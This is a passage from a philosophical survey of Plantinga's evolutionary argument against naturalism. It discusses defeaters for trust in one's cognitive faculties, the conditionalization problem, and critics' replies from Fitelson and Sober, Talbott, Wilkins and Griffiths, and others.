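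He makes the same point about a telephone that has worked for years. Its owner learns that nearly all of the manufacturer's phones are unreliable, and reasonably decides that she was lucky. Some invented figures show why. Suppose that 5 percent of the company's phones never drop a call, and that the rest drop one call in 20. An unreliable phone would complete 100 calls in a row with a probability of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. If the owner's phone has done so, the probability that it is reliable is:

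(1 × 0.05) / [(1 × 0.05) + (0.006 × 0.95)] ≈ 0.90

But suppose the owner's only evidence that her calls went through is the phone's "call completed" message, and the unreliable phones also display this message after every call. Both kinds of phone would produce a hundred such messages, so the probability that her phone is reliable stays at 0.05.

The naturalist's evidence of her own past success falls between these two cases. Random errors would probably have led to conflicts she would notice, but a consistent set of errors might not have. She also has to use her faculties to look for either kind. Merricks can reply that her trust in them never depended on a record of success. Still, the telephone example is persuasive largely because the phone's owner has such a record and can check it without relying on the phone.

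Merricks doubted that Plantinga could find a case in which someone starts with good reason for a belief and loses it solely because of a low or inscrutable conditional probability. Moon describes a plausible candidate, a pill called XX that destroys the cognitive reliability of 95 percent of the people who take it. If you know this and know that you have taken the pill, you seem to have a defeater for R, even though you trusted your faculties beforehand and may be among the other 5 percent.

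| Case | What the believer learns | Good reason for trust beforehand? | Independent check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demon | Its creatures have mainly false beliefs | Yes | No |
| Thermometer | Its maker sabotages some instruments | Yes | Another thermometer |
| Radio | Nobody knows who made it or why | No | Not on the topics it covers |
| Telephone | Nearly all the maker's phones are unreliable | Yes | Years of calls |
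| Pill XX | It makes 95 percent of takers unreliable | Yes | No |
| Naturalist's mind | Reliability is improbable or inscrutable, given its origin | Yes | No |

A defender of Merricks could object that the pill changes a mind that used to work, whereas a naturalist who learns about evolution finds out how her mind has always been. But a woman might discover that the hospital where she was born gave XX to every baby, and that 95 percent of them grew up with mostly false beliefs that seemed sensible to them. She has never formed beliefs without the pill's influence, but it is hard to see how she could go on trusting her faculties as before.

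This example makes the second step plausible if the probability is known to be low. But the woman's 95 percent figure comes from observing people who took the pill, while the naturalist has only Plantinga's estimate, which depends on disputed claims about the content of beliefs. The example also doesn't support the version of the argument in which the probability is inscrutable.

Merricks thought Plantinga would do better to look for a general principle about when low probabilities defeat beliefs, perhaps one about the origin of a person's faculties. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Plantinga responded with one. R has warrant, his term for what turns a true belief into knowledge, only if it comes from faculties whose purpose is to produce true beliefs. If undirected evolution produced those faculties, any purpose they have is to produce beliefs that increase fitness.

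Merricks had already discussed a similar idea in connection with another of Plantinga's analogies, in which a woman reads Freud and decides that belief in God comes from wish fulfillment. Because wish fulfillment doesn't aim at truth, she has a defeater for her own belief in God. Merricks points out that the woman no longer thinks the source of her belief aims at truth. A naturalist, however, may accept that truth-directed faculties were improbable and still believe that hers aim at truth. She can add that hearts contribute to reproduction by pumping blood, and that eyes and memories may contribute to it by getting things right. Plantinga's first step was supposed to establish whether eyes and memories do contribute in that way.

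### Common sense and experience as grounds for R

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid held that people are entitled to many common-sense beliefs without inferring them from anything else. In Beilby's collection, Michael Bergmann used this idea to defend the naturalist. He argued that our belief that our faculties are reliable is one of these, so it doesn't need support from N and E.

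Plantinga agrees that we believe R without inference and that it has a good deal of warrant, but he denies that this protects it from defeat. The factory visitor's belief about the widget shows that he is right. The visitor sees that the widget is red without inferring it from anything, but the foreman's remark about the lights still gives him a reason to doubt it.

The blogger exapologist (2010) argues that Plantinga can't consistently say this to Bergmann. Paul Draper argues that the pattern of pain and pleasure in the world is evidence against theism, and Plantinga replies that probabilistic inferences can't defeat beliefs with basic warrant. Exapologist says that if they can't, it is unclear how Plantinga's own argument could defeat naturalism, and if they can, Plantinga's reply to Draper fails.

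Plantinga could avoid this problem by saying that only some probabilistic inferences defeat basic beliefs. A woman who plainly sees a heron on her roof has little reason to doubt it when she learns that herons seldom land on roofs. She has much more reason if she learns that someone put a hallucinogen in her tea, because this casts doubt on her eyesight. Plantinga could say that evil is like the fact about herons and unguided evolution is like the hallucinogen. He would then have to give up any general claim that improbability can't defeat a basic belief, and show that unguided evolution casts as much doubt on our faculties as the hallucinogen does on her eyesight.

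Timothy O'Connor went further than Bergmann and argued that nothing could defeat R. O'Connor thought a mind designed to form true beliefs couldn't include a rule for giving up R, since following it would mean abandoning the attempt to form true beliefs. Plantinga replies by distinguishing two standards of rationality. A patient's mind may be working properly when she stays confident of recovery against the evidence, because optimism helps sick people get well. But if her mind aimed only at truth, she wouldn't be so confident. Plantinga thinks the naturalist's mind may also be working properly when she trusts her own faculties, but that she still has what he calls an alethic defeater for that trust, meaning she would give it up if her mind aimed only at truth.

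Richard Otte offered different grounds for R, objecting that Plantinga ignores information that would make R likely. Perhaps few of the possible worlds in which N and E are true contain reliable minds. But as we add information about our own world, we exclude more of the others, and R becomes more likely until it is certain. Otte saw that the difficulty is deciding how much information to include, and he suggested that we can take account of our experience without begging the question.

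Plantinga answered that once the naturalist has a defeater for R, more experience won't remove it. This doesn't fully answer Otte, because the naturalist had her experience before she heard of the argument, and Otte is asking whether the calculation should have included it from the start. Plantinga has a stronger answer if "experience" means only how things seem to us. A consistently deluded creature might have the same experiences, and in that case they would be no better evidence than the messages on the unreliable telephone. If "experience" includes facts about what we have successfully seen and remembered, it supports R, but only because we have already assumed that our sight and memory work.

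### The conditionalization problem

Information you already have can stop a low probability from giving you a reason for doubt. In another of Moon's examples, Alexa is fifteen, and few fifteen-year-olds can solve an advanced calculus problem. Ordinarily this would be a reason to doubt that she can. But if you already know that she is a mathematical genius taking advanced courses at MIT, her age gives you no such reason. This knowledge is a defeater-deflector, which stops a reason for doubt from arising, whereas a defeater-defeater removes one you already have.

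Plantinga considers a naturalist who tries to protect R in this way. She believes that the vast majority of Americans have reliable faculties and that she is an American. The probability of R given N, E and those beliefs is high. She could even add R itself, since

P(R | N and E and R) = 1

When someone judges how probable it is that her faculties are reliable (R), which of her beliefs may she take into account? Plantinga calls this the conditionalization problem. If she may include R itself, no low probability could ever give her a reason to doubt her faculties. A person who had taken the pill XX could say that the probability of R given the pill and R is 1, and keep trusting her faculties. But if she may include none of her beliefs, too much is defeated. She would have to doubt her faculties merely because most existing things have none.

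A natural compromise is to exclude only beliefs that depend on the source in question. On Moon's version, a belief can't deflect a doubt about a source if the belief, or the evidence for it, came from that source. Moon notes that Otte defended a similar principle. To support his version, Moon imagines a diner who has formed beliefs about the colors of the plastic bowls and painted walls around her. A trustworthy friend then tells her that her dinner contained YY, a pill that ruins most people's color vision. She can't defend her color vision by pointing out that the wall is red. She could defend it if a scientist had tested her earlier and told her that YY would not affect her, because she didn't learn this through color vision.

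Moon thinks the principle is nevertheless false. Suppose a trustworthy scientist tells a man that he is immune to XX, and the man then takes the pill. He had no reason to doubt his faculties before, and taking a pill he knows he is immune to doesn't give him one. But R concerns all his faculties, and everything he believes depends on them, including the belief that he is immune. Under the principle, he therefore couldn't use that belief.

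The order of events matters in this case. If the scientist speaks to the man two hours after he takes the pill, it is too late, because by then he has reason to doubt that he has heard or understood her correctly. The factory visitor, by contrast, can trust his eyes if a trustworthy friend tells him that the foreman likes to play tricks on visitors and lies about the lights. It makes no difference whether he hears this before or after the foreman speaks, because the foreman gave him no reason to doubt his friend.

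Plantinga admits he has no "complete and rigorous answer" to the conditionalization problem, but he places some limits on deflectors. He doesn't allow R itself to be one. Fitelson and Sober also quote a passage from his 1994 manuscript about beliefs that would make R probable without being logically connected to it. He says that such beliefs derive their warrant from R's, and that it is hard to see where else they could get it. This would exclude the naturalist's belief about Americans if she accepts it only because she already trusts her faculties.

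The same manuscript contains a principle that makes this limit awkward for Plantinga. If someone rationally believes that one belief gets its warrant from another, the first can't defeat the second. Fitelson and Sober point out that many naturalists think their warrant for N and E depends on their warrant for R. By Plantinga's principle, N and E then can't defeat R.

Plantinga can't easily accept that result, because it would also protect the person who took XX. Her belief that she took the pill depends on her faculties as much as a naturalist's belief in evolution does. He could say that a belief's warrant doesn't derive from R merely because the belief depends on one's faculties. But then the warrant of the belief about Americans may not derive from R either, and he would need another reason to exclude it. His tests therefore don't settle which beliefs a naturalist may use.

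Plantinga says that we can recognize a defeater in a particular case without a general rule, and that we can do so in the naturalist's case. The pill supports the first part, since nobody needs a theory of deflectors to see that taking XX is a reason for doubt. The second part is less obvious, but Moon's examples offer some help. The man who is immune to XX received his information before he took the pill, when he had no reason to distrust his faculties. The diner formed her color beliefs after eating the YY but before she knew about it. The naturalist resembles the diner, because evolution had already shaped her faculties when she formed her first belief.

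That resemblance is a problem for a naturalist who grants that P(R | N and E) is low and then looks for a deflector. She is in a better position if she disputes the estimate, because until she accepts it she has no defeater for R and can use her reasoning to argue that the content of useful brain states usually matches what causes them.

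## From doubt about one's faculties to the self-defeat of naturalism

Plantinga's third step concerns a naturalist who accepts his low estimate and agrees that it gives her a defeater for R. It requires that she can neither get rid of the defeater nor confine it to some of her beliefs.

### Why no test can restore her trust

You regained confidence in the Frisian lifeguard's swimming when you learned that he had passed a demanding course. You could trust that evidence because the statistic that made you doubt him gave you no reason to doubt the university that ran the course.

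Plantinga asks whether the naturalist could do something similar by visiting a "cognitive-reliability laboratory" at MIT for a check-up. She would have to rely on her faculties to believe that MIT exists, that she went there and that she passed. He quotes Thomas Reid's remark that if we doubt a man's honesty, it is ridiculous to ask him whether he is honest. Following William Alston, he calls such arguments epistemically circular, meaning that anyone who uses one must already rely on the source of belief it defends. Every argument for R is circular in this way, because the naturalist needs her faculties to believe the premises and to see that the conclusion follows.

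Plantinga doesn't think people must prove R, the claim that their cognitive faculties are reliable, before they trust those faculties. He agrees with Reid that it is arbitrary to require reason to justify trust in perception when both faculties have the same source. Circularity is a problem only once a person has a reason to doubt R. Similarly, we can take a man's word until we have evidence that he lies, but after that his word can't clear him. So the claim that nothing can defeat the defeater for R doesn't count against a naturalist who never acquired that defeater.

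### Whether every belief falls with R

Fitelson and Sober object that Plantinga moves too quickly from doubt about R, the claim that our cognitive faculties are reliable, to doubt about all our other beliefs. A reason to doubt that at least 90 percent of our beliefs are true may not be a reason to doubt that at least 50 percent are. They say he must also give the naturalist a reason to doubt that even a significant minority of her beliefs are true.

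They are right about the logic, but the weaker claim alone wouldn't help the naturalist much. If half the reports in a newspaper are true and she can't tell which half, she shouldn't believe any report just because the newspaper printed it.

She could do better by dividing her beliefs according to their source. Suppose she has 100 beliefs. Sixty come from sight, which is right 95 percent of the time, and 40 come from philosophical speculation, which is right 20 percent of the time. About 57 of the first group and 8 of the second are true. That makes 65, well short of three quarters, so R is false, but she can still reasonably believe what she sees.

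James Van Cleve asked in Beilby's collection why the naturalist, even if she has a defeater for R, should have one for everything she believes, and what general principle supports the inference. Plantinga answered that once a person has asked whether she can trust a source, and has found a reason for doubt that nothing removes, she also has a reason to doubt everything she thinks she believes only because of that source. All the naturalist's beliefs come from her faculties, so a defeater for R gives her a reason to doubt all of them.

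This is plausible for a single source, such as the radio on the distant planet, but less so for a collection of sources. In the example of the 100 beliefs, the woman's faculties are unreliable as a whole, but it would be unreasonable for her to distrust her eyes because she speculates badly. Plantinga can avoid this difficulty by arguing for each faculty separately that it is unlikely to be reliable. If the content of beliefs doesn't affect behavior, selection favors reliable sight no more than reliable speculation. If content does affect behavior in the case of sight, the doubt may not extend to what she sees, but that wouldn't by itself rescue naturalism, because people don't arrive at naturalism by sight alone.

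### The loop

A defeater for every belief also defeats the beliefs that produced it. Reasonable Faith's *#708 Plantinga's EAAN Once More* (2020) prints a letter to the philosopher William Lane Craig from a reader who admired the argument but came to think it defeats itself, as naturalism is supposed to. The reader's objection has four steps.

1. The naturalist trusts her faculties, so she accepts N, E and Plantinga's estimate.
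2. These beliefs give her a defeater for R, and therefore for all her beliefs.
3. N, E and the estimate are among those beliefs, so she loses her grounds for doubting R.
4. Without grounds for doubt, she trusts her faculties again, which takes her back to the first step.

Plantinga accepts the first three steps and calls the result "a self-defeating defeater". He compares the naturalist to David Hume, who followed his reasoning into doubt about everything, including his doubts, and found relief only in dinner and backgammon with his friends. But Plantinga rejects the fourth step. In a note, he argues that someone with a defeater for her defeater isn't back where she started, because the new defeater is also a defeater for R. She gave up her grounds for doubt only because she distrusted her own mind, so giving them up is hardly a reason to trust it.

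A pilot would face a similar problem if a light on her instrument panel came on to warn her that the panel was unreliable. If she trusts everything on the panel, she must trust the light, which gives her reason to distrust the panel. But then she has no reason to believe the light either. She still can't go back to trusting everything, because if the light is wrong, at least one thing on the panel is faulty.

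The example supports Plantinga's rejection of the fourth step, but the altimeter and compass may be working perfectly, and the only fault may be in the light. Similarly, the naturalist can conclude that she has made one mistake in the argument, perhaps about the content of beliefs. It is easier to believe this than that her whole mind is untrustworthy. Plantinga would say that the mistake was naturalism. He could also object that she is using suspect faculties to look for the mistake, but so is anyone who gives up naturalism because of his argument. The loop is a reason for her to reject one of the premises, but it doesn't show which one.

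### Talbott's twenty scientists

William Talbott would stop the loop earlier. In Beilby's collection, he argued that people can, without objectionable circularity, use their faculties to judge those faculties reliable if they consider all the available evidence and have no other basis for thinking them unreliable. He and Plantinga tested this idea on an imaginary pill, XX, which makes 95 percent of the people who take it unreliable.

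In *It's No Illusion!*, Plantinga imagines believing that he has taken the drug XX and that a gene protects 5 percent of people from it. His doctor then seems to phone and tell him he has the gene. Plantinga thinks this doesn't remove his defeater, because he may have hallucinated the call. Philosophical Disquisitions' *end of skeptical theism part 9* (2010) describes a similar case in which a friend has taken the drug and can't function if he believes his faculties are impaired. He tells you his doctor said he was immune, and you realize he probably hallucinated the conversation. Plantinga recommends looking at such cases from the outside, because people have a powerful urge to trust their own minds and a weaker urge to trust other people's.

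Talbott replied with a more elaborate case. Twenty scientists take XX, and each believes that exactly one of them has the gene. They also believe that those without the gene will have coherent experiences, but will think they are training pink elephants and will forget their chemistry. One scientist, Helen, seems to see the others acting as if they were training elephants. She sees no elephants and still seems to know her chemistry. Talbott thinks she can conclude that she is the one with the gene.

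Plantinga objects that coherence is hard to define and that people can be wrong about it. To know that her experience has been continuous, Helen has to remember how things looked a moment ago, and XX damages memory. She can take for granted only that her experience seems coherent. If we knew that Sam had taken XX, and then learned that his experience seemed coherent to him, we would still put the probability that he was reliable at about 0.05. Plantinga thinks the same is true of Helen.

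The value of Helen's evidence depends on how many victims would have experiences like hers. If we call that proportion q, and assume that the person with the gene would certainly have such experiences, then:

P(gene | experience) = 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95q)

If every victim would have them, q is 1 and the probability stays at 0.05, as Plantinga says. If one victim in 20 would, the probability rises to about 0.51. If none would, it is 1.

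In Talbott's story, q is zero because all the victims think they are elephant trainers. An observer who hasn't taken XX and knows the story from a good source should therefore conclude that Helen has the gene. Plantinga disagrees because he supposes that we have to rely on Helen's memory for the story. Helen herself does have to rely on it, and XX may have given her a false memory of what it does. So she is in a worse position than the observer, and Plantinga's doubts about her are reasonable even though an outside observer need not share them.

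The naturalist also has to estimate q, the probability that a creature with mostly false beliefs would have experiences as orderly as hers. She has no observer with an undamaged mind to consult.

Talbott's last example involves a substance called ZZ, which also destroys reliability. A man learns that he was exposed to it as a child, but that he and all the other children in the world received a cure. Plantinga agrees that this man has no defeater, since he learns of the danger and the cure together, but denies that the naturalist has learned of any cure. If she offered a causal theory of content as the cure, she would be giving a reason to reject the low estimate in the first place.

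### A belief that no evidence could support

If the argument succeeds, N and E joins a small group of claims that might be true but that nobody could rationally believe. Moore's sentence about the rain is one example. Cross adds another, based on the work of the logician Frederic Fitch, which has the form "P, but nobody will ever know that P". For instance, it could be true that a coin at the bottom of the sea is lying heads up and nobody will ever know it, but anyone who knew the first half would make the second half false. Cross notes that such sentences trouble even very knowledgeable people, regardless of how probable the sentences are, and the same is true of naturalism if Plantinga is right.

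Low conditional probability alone can't explain how a belief could defeat itself. As Fitelson and Sober point out, the probability of any claim given that same claim is 1, so the conjunction of N and E doesn't make itself improbable. Plantinga can reach self-defeat only through R, which is why the principle about sources matters so much to him.

Cross also argues that a naturalist whom Plantinga convinces has no rational way to become a theist. If she reasoned from the failure of naturalism to the existence of God, she would be relying on beliefs she now has reason to distrust. Pascal's wager offers unbelievers a prudential reason to seek faith, but practical reasoning of this kind wouldn't help her either, because she would have to trust her own judgment of the stakes. Cross calls Plantinga's argument the "most Calvinist" of its kind because it silences the naturalist and offers her only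 skepticism.

The naturalist might stop believing in naturalism without adopting an alternative. Plantinga argues that this wouldn't help, because someone who is agnostic about where her faculties came from, or undecided between theism and naturalism, can't assign a probability to R and so also has a defeater. This claim goes well beyond an argument about evolution. It also depends on the version of the second step in which an inscrutable probability is enough to produce a defeater, which is the weaker version. If only a low probability produces one, the naturalist can escape the defeater by suspending judgment about naturalism.

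Or she might keep N and give up E, though Plantinga calls evolution "the only game in town" for a naturalist. Fitelson and Sober reply that E refers to the mechanisms in current theory, and that if biologists found the theory inadequate, naturalists could look for a better one. This shows that N doesn't require E, but it does little to help the naturalist, because she could accept only another unguided process, and Plantinga could ask how likely that process was to produce reliable minds.

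### Whether theism escapes

The philosopher D. Blake Roeber compares Plantinga's argument with one in Descartes's *Meditations*, which also gives theists an advantage over atheists. Descartes argued that knowing God exists protects a person from the worry that an evil demon is deceiving him. But his argument is circular, because he used his reason to prove that God exists and is no deceiver, and then relied on that conclusion to justify trusting his reason.

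Ernest Sosa, who also drew on Descartes, argued in Beilby's collection that anyone who tries to justify trusting her own mind faces problems of circularity. He saw no reason why a naturalist couldn't use her faculties to develop a view of herself and her surroundings that explains why those faculties work well. Plantinga replied that the naturalist can no doubt think up such a story, but that it won't remove a defeater she already has.

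Fitelson and Sober likewise hold that neither side can answer a sceptic who challenges every observation and every rule of inference at once. A naturalist can't justify science from the ground up, and a theist who appeals to a truthful God is relying on reasoning the sceptic has already challenged. They think evolutionists should respond to the fallibility of their theorizing with humility and careful work, but that this fallibility isn't self-defeating.

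Plantinga can accept most of this, because he claims only that theism gives theists no defeater for R, not that they can prove it. Without a defeater, they don't need a proof. If God made human beings in his image, R is likely even if he used evolution to do it.

Some biblical passages are awkward for a theist who trusts her faculties on these grounds. In 1 Kings 22, God puts a lying spirit in the mouths of King Ahab's prophets, and in 2 Thessalonians 2 he sends people a strong delusion so that they will believe a lie. But these passages concern particular people, and someone God deceives on one occasion may still have generally reliable faculties. A more serious difficulty arises for theists who answer the problem of evil by saying that God may have reasons for allowing suffering that humans can't understand. They have to explain why he couldn't also have such reasons for allowing widespread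 error. Van Cleve raised the related doubt that people, even if made in God's image, might fall as far short of him in reliability as they do in power and goodness.

Everything also depends on what the creator wants. One who wanted obedient or amusing creatures might not care whether their beliefs were true. Suppose, with invented figures, that a creator is as likely to care about truth as not, and that the probability of R is 0.95 if he does and 0.2 if he doesn't. Then:

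P(R | some creator) = (0.95 × 0.5) + (0.2 × 0.5) = 0.575

This is hardly better than the 0.55 that Plantinga gives naturalism on one set of estimates. Someone who believed only that some kind of creator exists would have nearly as much reason for doubt as the naturalist.

A theist can reply that she believes in a particular God, who wants people to have knowledge, and this brings the figure back to 0.95. But a naturalist may also believe something more specific than N and E, such as a theory on which the content of a belief depends on its usual causes. Each of these beliefs makes R more likely without being R itself. Plantinga could rightly say that the doctrine of God's image is central to Christianity, whereas naturalists disagree about content, but this doesn't show that the doctrine is better supported than the theory. The theist has the advantage only if she has good reason to believe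 in a God who cares about human knowledge and the naturalist lacks comparable reason to think that selection favors true beliefs.

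## Reliability in practical and theoretical matters

Fitelson and Sober proposed dividing R by subject, and the answer may differ between subjects. They wrote that it would be no surprise if evolution had made people highly reliable about practical matters that affect survival and reproduction, but less gifted at philosophy, theology and theoretical science.

Plantinga allows that natural selection might favor true beliefs about matters closely tied to survival, but this concession does not cover most intellectual work. He has remarked that few people need Gödel's theorems on the limits of mathematical proof in order to reproduce. The same is true of the theory of evolution. A naturalist who can trust her beliefs about tigers and rain still has to explain why she trusts her beliefs about the history of life.

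### From natural selection to true belief

Boudry and Vlerick set out the positive case for the reliability of evolved minds in nine steps, drawing on work by Helen De Cruz and colleagues. Besides Plantinga, critics of this case include the American philosopher Stephen Stich, who questioned such arguments in *The Fragmentation of Reason* (1990). The table shows the main steps each critic has challenged.

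| Step | Claim | Critics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Organisms have to interact with their environment to survive and reproduce. | – |
| 2 | An organism's beliefs guide this interaction. | Plantinga |
| 3 | So there is a correlation between an organism's fitness and its beliefs. | – |
| 4 | True beliefs are on the whole better guides to action than false ones. | Plantinga, Stich |
| 5 | Beliefs have a basis in the brain. | Plantinga (on how content depends on it) |
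| 6 | So selection weeds out brain structures that give rise to false beliefs. | – |
| 7 | Natural selection is the main force in evolution. | Stich |
| 8 | So evolution produces organisms whose beliefs are mostly true. | – |
| 9 | Our belief in evolutionary naturalism is justified. | Plantinga |

Plantinga's objections to steps 2, 4 and 5 come from his doubts about content and from stories like that of Paul and the tiger. Even if those objections fail, step 8 does not sufficiently support step 9. People who are nearly always right about food, weather and their neighbors could have mostly true beliefs and still be wrong about naturalism.

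Stich objects to step 7 because selection is not the only force in evolution. Chance decides the fate of many genes. By a standard approximation, a new mutation that gives its bearers 1 percent more offspring has about a 2 percent chance of spreading through a large population, so a gene for slightly better judgment could easily have disappeared.

This shows that step 8 is not certain, but Plantinga's question is about probability, and chance alone is unlikely to build and maintain an organ that uses so much energy. Wilkins and Griffiths point out in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in three domains* that the human brain makes up about 2 percent of the body's mass but uses about 20 percent of its oxygen.

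### When a false alarm pays

Stich also argued that a false belief can be useful if it errs on the side of caution. In *EVAAN*, Blondé (2023) cites James Sage's example of a faculty that often makes an animal wrongly believe that a predator is nearby.

Suppose a hominid hears the grass rustle 100 times, and a tiger is there five of those times. Running away uses one unit of her energy, and staying put when there is a tiger does her 100 units of harm. She loses 100 units if she always runs and 500 if she never does. So she does better to run every time, and if she runs because she believes a tiger is there, her belief is false 95 times out of 100.

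Someone who runs whenever a tiger might be near doesn't need to believe that one is there. She could believe only that there might be a tiger, which would be true every time, and run just as often. Cautious behavior is therefore weak evidence of false belief, at least in creatures that can think about probabilities. For a simpler animal, false alarms may be the least demanding way to stay safe.

Wilkins and Griffiths quote Stich's statement of the general worry: "natural selection does not care about truth; it cares only about reproductive success." They think this contrast is confused. Some frogs, for example, signal to one another by waving a raised back leg. Biologists can ask whether selection favored this signal because it is silent, and so doesn't attract predators, or because other frogs can notice it where running water drowns out their calls. The second explanation is more likely,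 since leg-waving has evolved several times in species that live by noisy streams. But it makes no sense to ask whether selection favored leg-waving because it works in noisy places or because it increases fitness, since it increases fitness by working in noisy places. Wilkins and Griffiths think that tracking the truth is likewise a way of increasing fitness. Michael Deem, whom Blondé also cites, observes that peacocks have showy plumage even though selection doesn't care about that either.

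The frog example shows what is wrong with Stich's sentence, but it doesn't refute Plantinga's argument. Plantinga can agree that brains increase fitness by tracking the environment, and add that they could do so with brain states that occur at the right times but have false content.

Wilkins and Griffiths also claim less than Plantinga's critics need. They say that an organism tracks truth as well as it can if it gets as much relevant truth as its resources allow and accepts no more error than it must. An animal that treats every rustle as a tiger may meet this standard even though nearly all its alarms are false. To reach R, a naturalist has to add that people form most of their beliefs in situations where false positives and false negatives differ less in how much harm they do. That seems likely for beliefs about where the river is or who one's sister is.

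### The search for useful false beliefs

In *The evolution of misbelief* (2009), Ryan McKay and Daniel Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection had favored for their own sake. They excluded delusions and other errors that result from a breakdown, as well as errors that are side effects of a mind working normally. A straight stick looks bent in water, for instance, because healthy eyes don't correct for the way water bends light. They also excluded cases in which a creature acts cautiously without believing anything false, as when the hominid runs because there might be a tiger.

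A car mirror illustrates why side effects don't count. Some mirrors make other cars look farther away than they are. Drivers benefit from the wide view these mirrors provide, and the distortion is only a side effect of that view.

McKay and Dennett found that only one of the candidates they examined, positive illusions, met their conditions. Positive illusions are unrealistically favorable views that people hold of themselves and their prospects. For example, most drivers think they are safer than the typical driver, but at most half of all drivers can be.

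Other researchers read the evidence differently. Wilson and Lynn (2010) replied that adaptive belief systems rely heavily on false beliefs, but that the case for positive illusions is weak. In *Our evolving beliefs about evolved misbelief*, their response to the published comments, McKay and Dennett (2009) reported that some commentators saw no convincing evidence of any adaptive false belief, while others thought the evidence was obvious and widespread.

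If McKay and Dennett are right, their result counts against Plantinga's claim that for every true adaptive belief we can easily come up with a false one. Philosophers can invent any number of false adaptive beliefs, but McKay and Dennett's search for real ones found only one kind. The result is weaker evidence for R, because false beliefs could be common as side effects even if useful false beliefs are rare. McKay and Dennett were also limited to errors that humans can detect. If everyone had always made the same consistent mistake about trees, no survey of human beliefs would reveal it.

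Plantinga gives religion as an example of a belief that naturalists would consider false but adaptive. Wilkins and Griffiths describe two kinds of explanation for religious belief. In the first, people are so alert to other agents that they suspect a hidden agent behind natural events, much as a nervous bird mistakes a harmless bird overhead for a hawk. In the second, shared religious belief helps a group hold together. They argue that even in the second case, selection could have produced the useful error only in minds that already tracked truth about other things. They compare this to harmless insects that look like poisonous ones and are protected by the resemblance only where poisonous insects with the same colors exist. So a naturalist can consistently say that religion is a widespread error and that most human beliefs are true.

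### From everyday beliefs to science

Wilkins and Griffiths call an argument that links practical success to truth a "Milvian bridge." The name comes from a battle in 312 that, by tradition, Constantine won because his Christian beliefs were true and his opponents' beliefs were false. They think such a bridge supports everyday beliefs about bodies and their positions, because an animal that acts on false beliefs of this kind wastes effort. They admit that no such bridge directly supports scientific beliefs, since our ancestors gained nothing from being right about calculus or quantum physics.

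Instead, they propose an indirect one. If we can trust everyday perception and reasoning, we can use them to assess the data and arguments that scientists give for their conclusions. We can assess new methods in the same way, and also use perception and reasoning to find their own faults.

Suppose someone puts one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both in lukewarm water. The water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. She knows it is the same water, so she learns that her skin is an unreliable guide to temperature. She can then try a thermometer, check that its reading rises whenever she heats the water, and rely on it when her hands feel different temperatures. She needs ordinary sight and reasoning to do this, but not a special evolved talent for studying heat.

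Science sometimes seems to contradict the everyday beliefs it started from. The physicist Arthur Eddington contrasted the solid table he wrote on with the table physics describes, which is mostly empty space. If the everyday belief that the table is solid were false, science would have discredited its own starting point. Wilkins and Griffiths answer that everyday concepts are one of several legitimate ways to classify things. Other animals see ultraviolet colors that we can't, but this doesn't make it false that grass is green. Similarly, Eddington's table is solid in the everyday sense that it holds up someone leaning on it, and physics explains why it does.

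Boudry and Vlerick add that scientists rarely rely on their unaided minds. Generations of biologists gathered the evidence for evolution from fossils, living species and genes, using microscopes to see things too small for the naked eye and mathematics for work they could not have done in their heads. They also depended on one another. Suppose that 101 researchers each have a 0.6 chance of answering a yes-or-no question correctly, and that their mistakes are independent. The majority will then be right about 98 percent of the time.

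Both conditions matter. If a shared bias makes all the researchers err together, the majority will be right only 60 percent of the time. If they err independently but each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 2 percent of the time. Cooperation therefore can't make a group reliable when its members are usually wrong, and it does little to correct an error they all share.

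Scientists have nevertheless overcome some shared biases, for example in developing evolutionary theory. People tend to think that each species has a fixed inner nature and that anything complex and useful must have a purpose. Boudry and Vlerick point out that Darwin's theory conflicts with both intuitions. They also cite Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgment and slower, deliberate thought, which can catch many of the errors in fast judgment. If people could never catch such errors, psychologists could not have discovered the biases.

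Geoff Childers likewise argues that human faculties are less reliable than people tend to think, and that this helps explain why science is useful. Like Boudry and Vlerick, he also applies this doubt to religion. Belief in a creator fits the intuition that complex things have a purpose, so a theist might have particular reason to distrust it. Boudry and Vlerick quote Childers as saying that an atheist has "a license to wonder" whether belief in God is one of the false but adaptive dispositions that Plantinga describes.

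Cognition and Culture's *Is the spell broken* objects that most religious ideas have also gone through a long cultural evolution, so anyone who defends scientific ideas on that basis should defend religious ones too. But a long history makes ideas of either kind more reliable only if people tend to drop the false ones. An astronomer who predicts an eclipse on the wrong day has to give up some belief, whereas believers can often reinterpret a failed prophecy. Theologians do examine one another's arguments, and a theist can claim that her beliefs survive this criticism. But philosophers who defend naturalism are in much the same position, because they too depend mainly on argument.

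### The "foundationalist fallacy"

Boudry and Vlerick accuse Plantinga of what they call the "foundationalist fallacy," the assumption that knowledge must collapse if its foundations are not completely secure. They think he makes this mistake when he argues from the unreliability of our natural faculties to the unreliability of science. They cite the philosopher John Clendinnen against him, who argued that beliefs that start with weak support can strengthen one another as evidence accumulates. A detective may have little confidence in any of three witnesses, but if they have never met and all describe the same unusual car, she can reasonably become confident that it was there.

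The accusation is fair against anyone who argues that science must be unreliable because people make many mistakes. But Plantinga's third step concerns someone who no longer trusts any of her faculties. She can't do what the detective does, because the detective has to trust her own hearing to build a case from weak witnesses.

Science can therefore improve on our faculties only if they are at least partly trustworthy. This makes Plantinga's concession about survival more important than it looks. If he allows that people are reliable about what they see and handle, a biologist can use those beliefs to check her instruments, colleagues and theories. Plantinga would then need a further argument to cast doubt on evolution (E). If he withdraws the concession, the naturalist has to go back to arguing about the content of beliefs.

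### Whether experience can test naturalism

Trusting biology doesn't by itself justify believing that there is no God. In 2012 Plantinga sent John Wilkins, who had criticized the argument online, a version in which R is only the claim that our faculties are reliable about metaphysical beliefs. Wilkins (2012) quotes it in full in *Plantinga's EAAN revisited*. The steps are the same as before, but the defeater covers only metaphysical beliefs, so Plantinga has to add the premise that the conjunction of N and E is a metaphysical belief.

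Blondé defends a similar argument in more detail. He grants that if naturalism and evolutionary theory are both true, beliefs that people can test by experience are often reliable. He thinks this is partly because our ancestors judged one another's intelligence by whether their testable beliefs turned out to be true, and chose leaders and partners accordingly. A cow could believe that an electric fence was a poisonous snake and be no worse off, but a person who said this would lose the respect of her companions.

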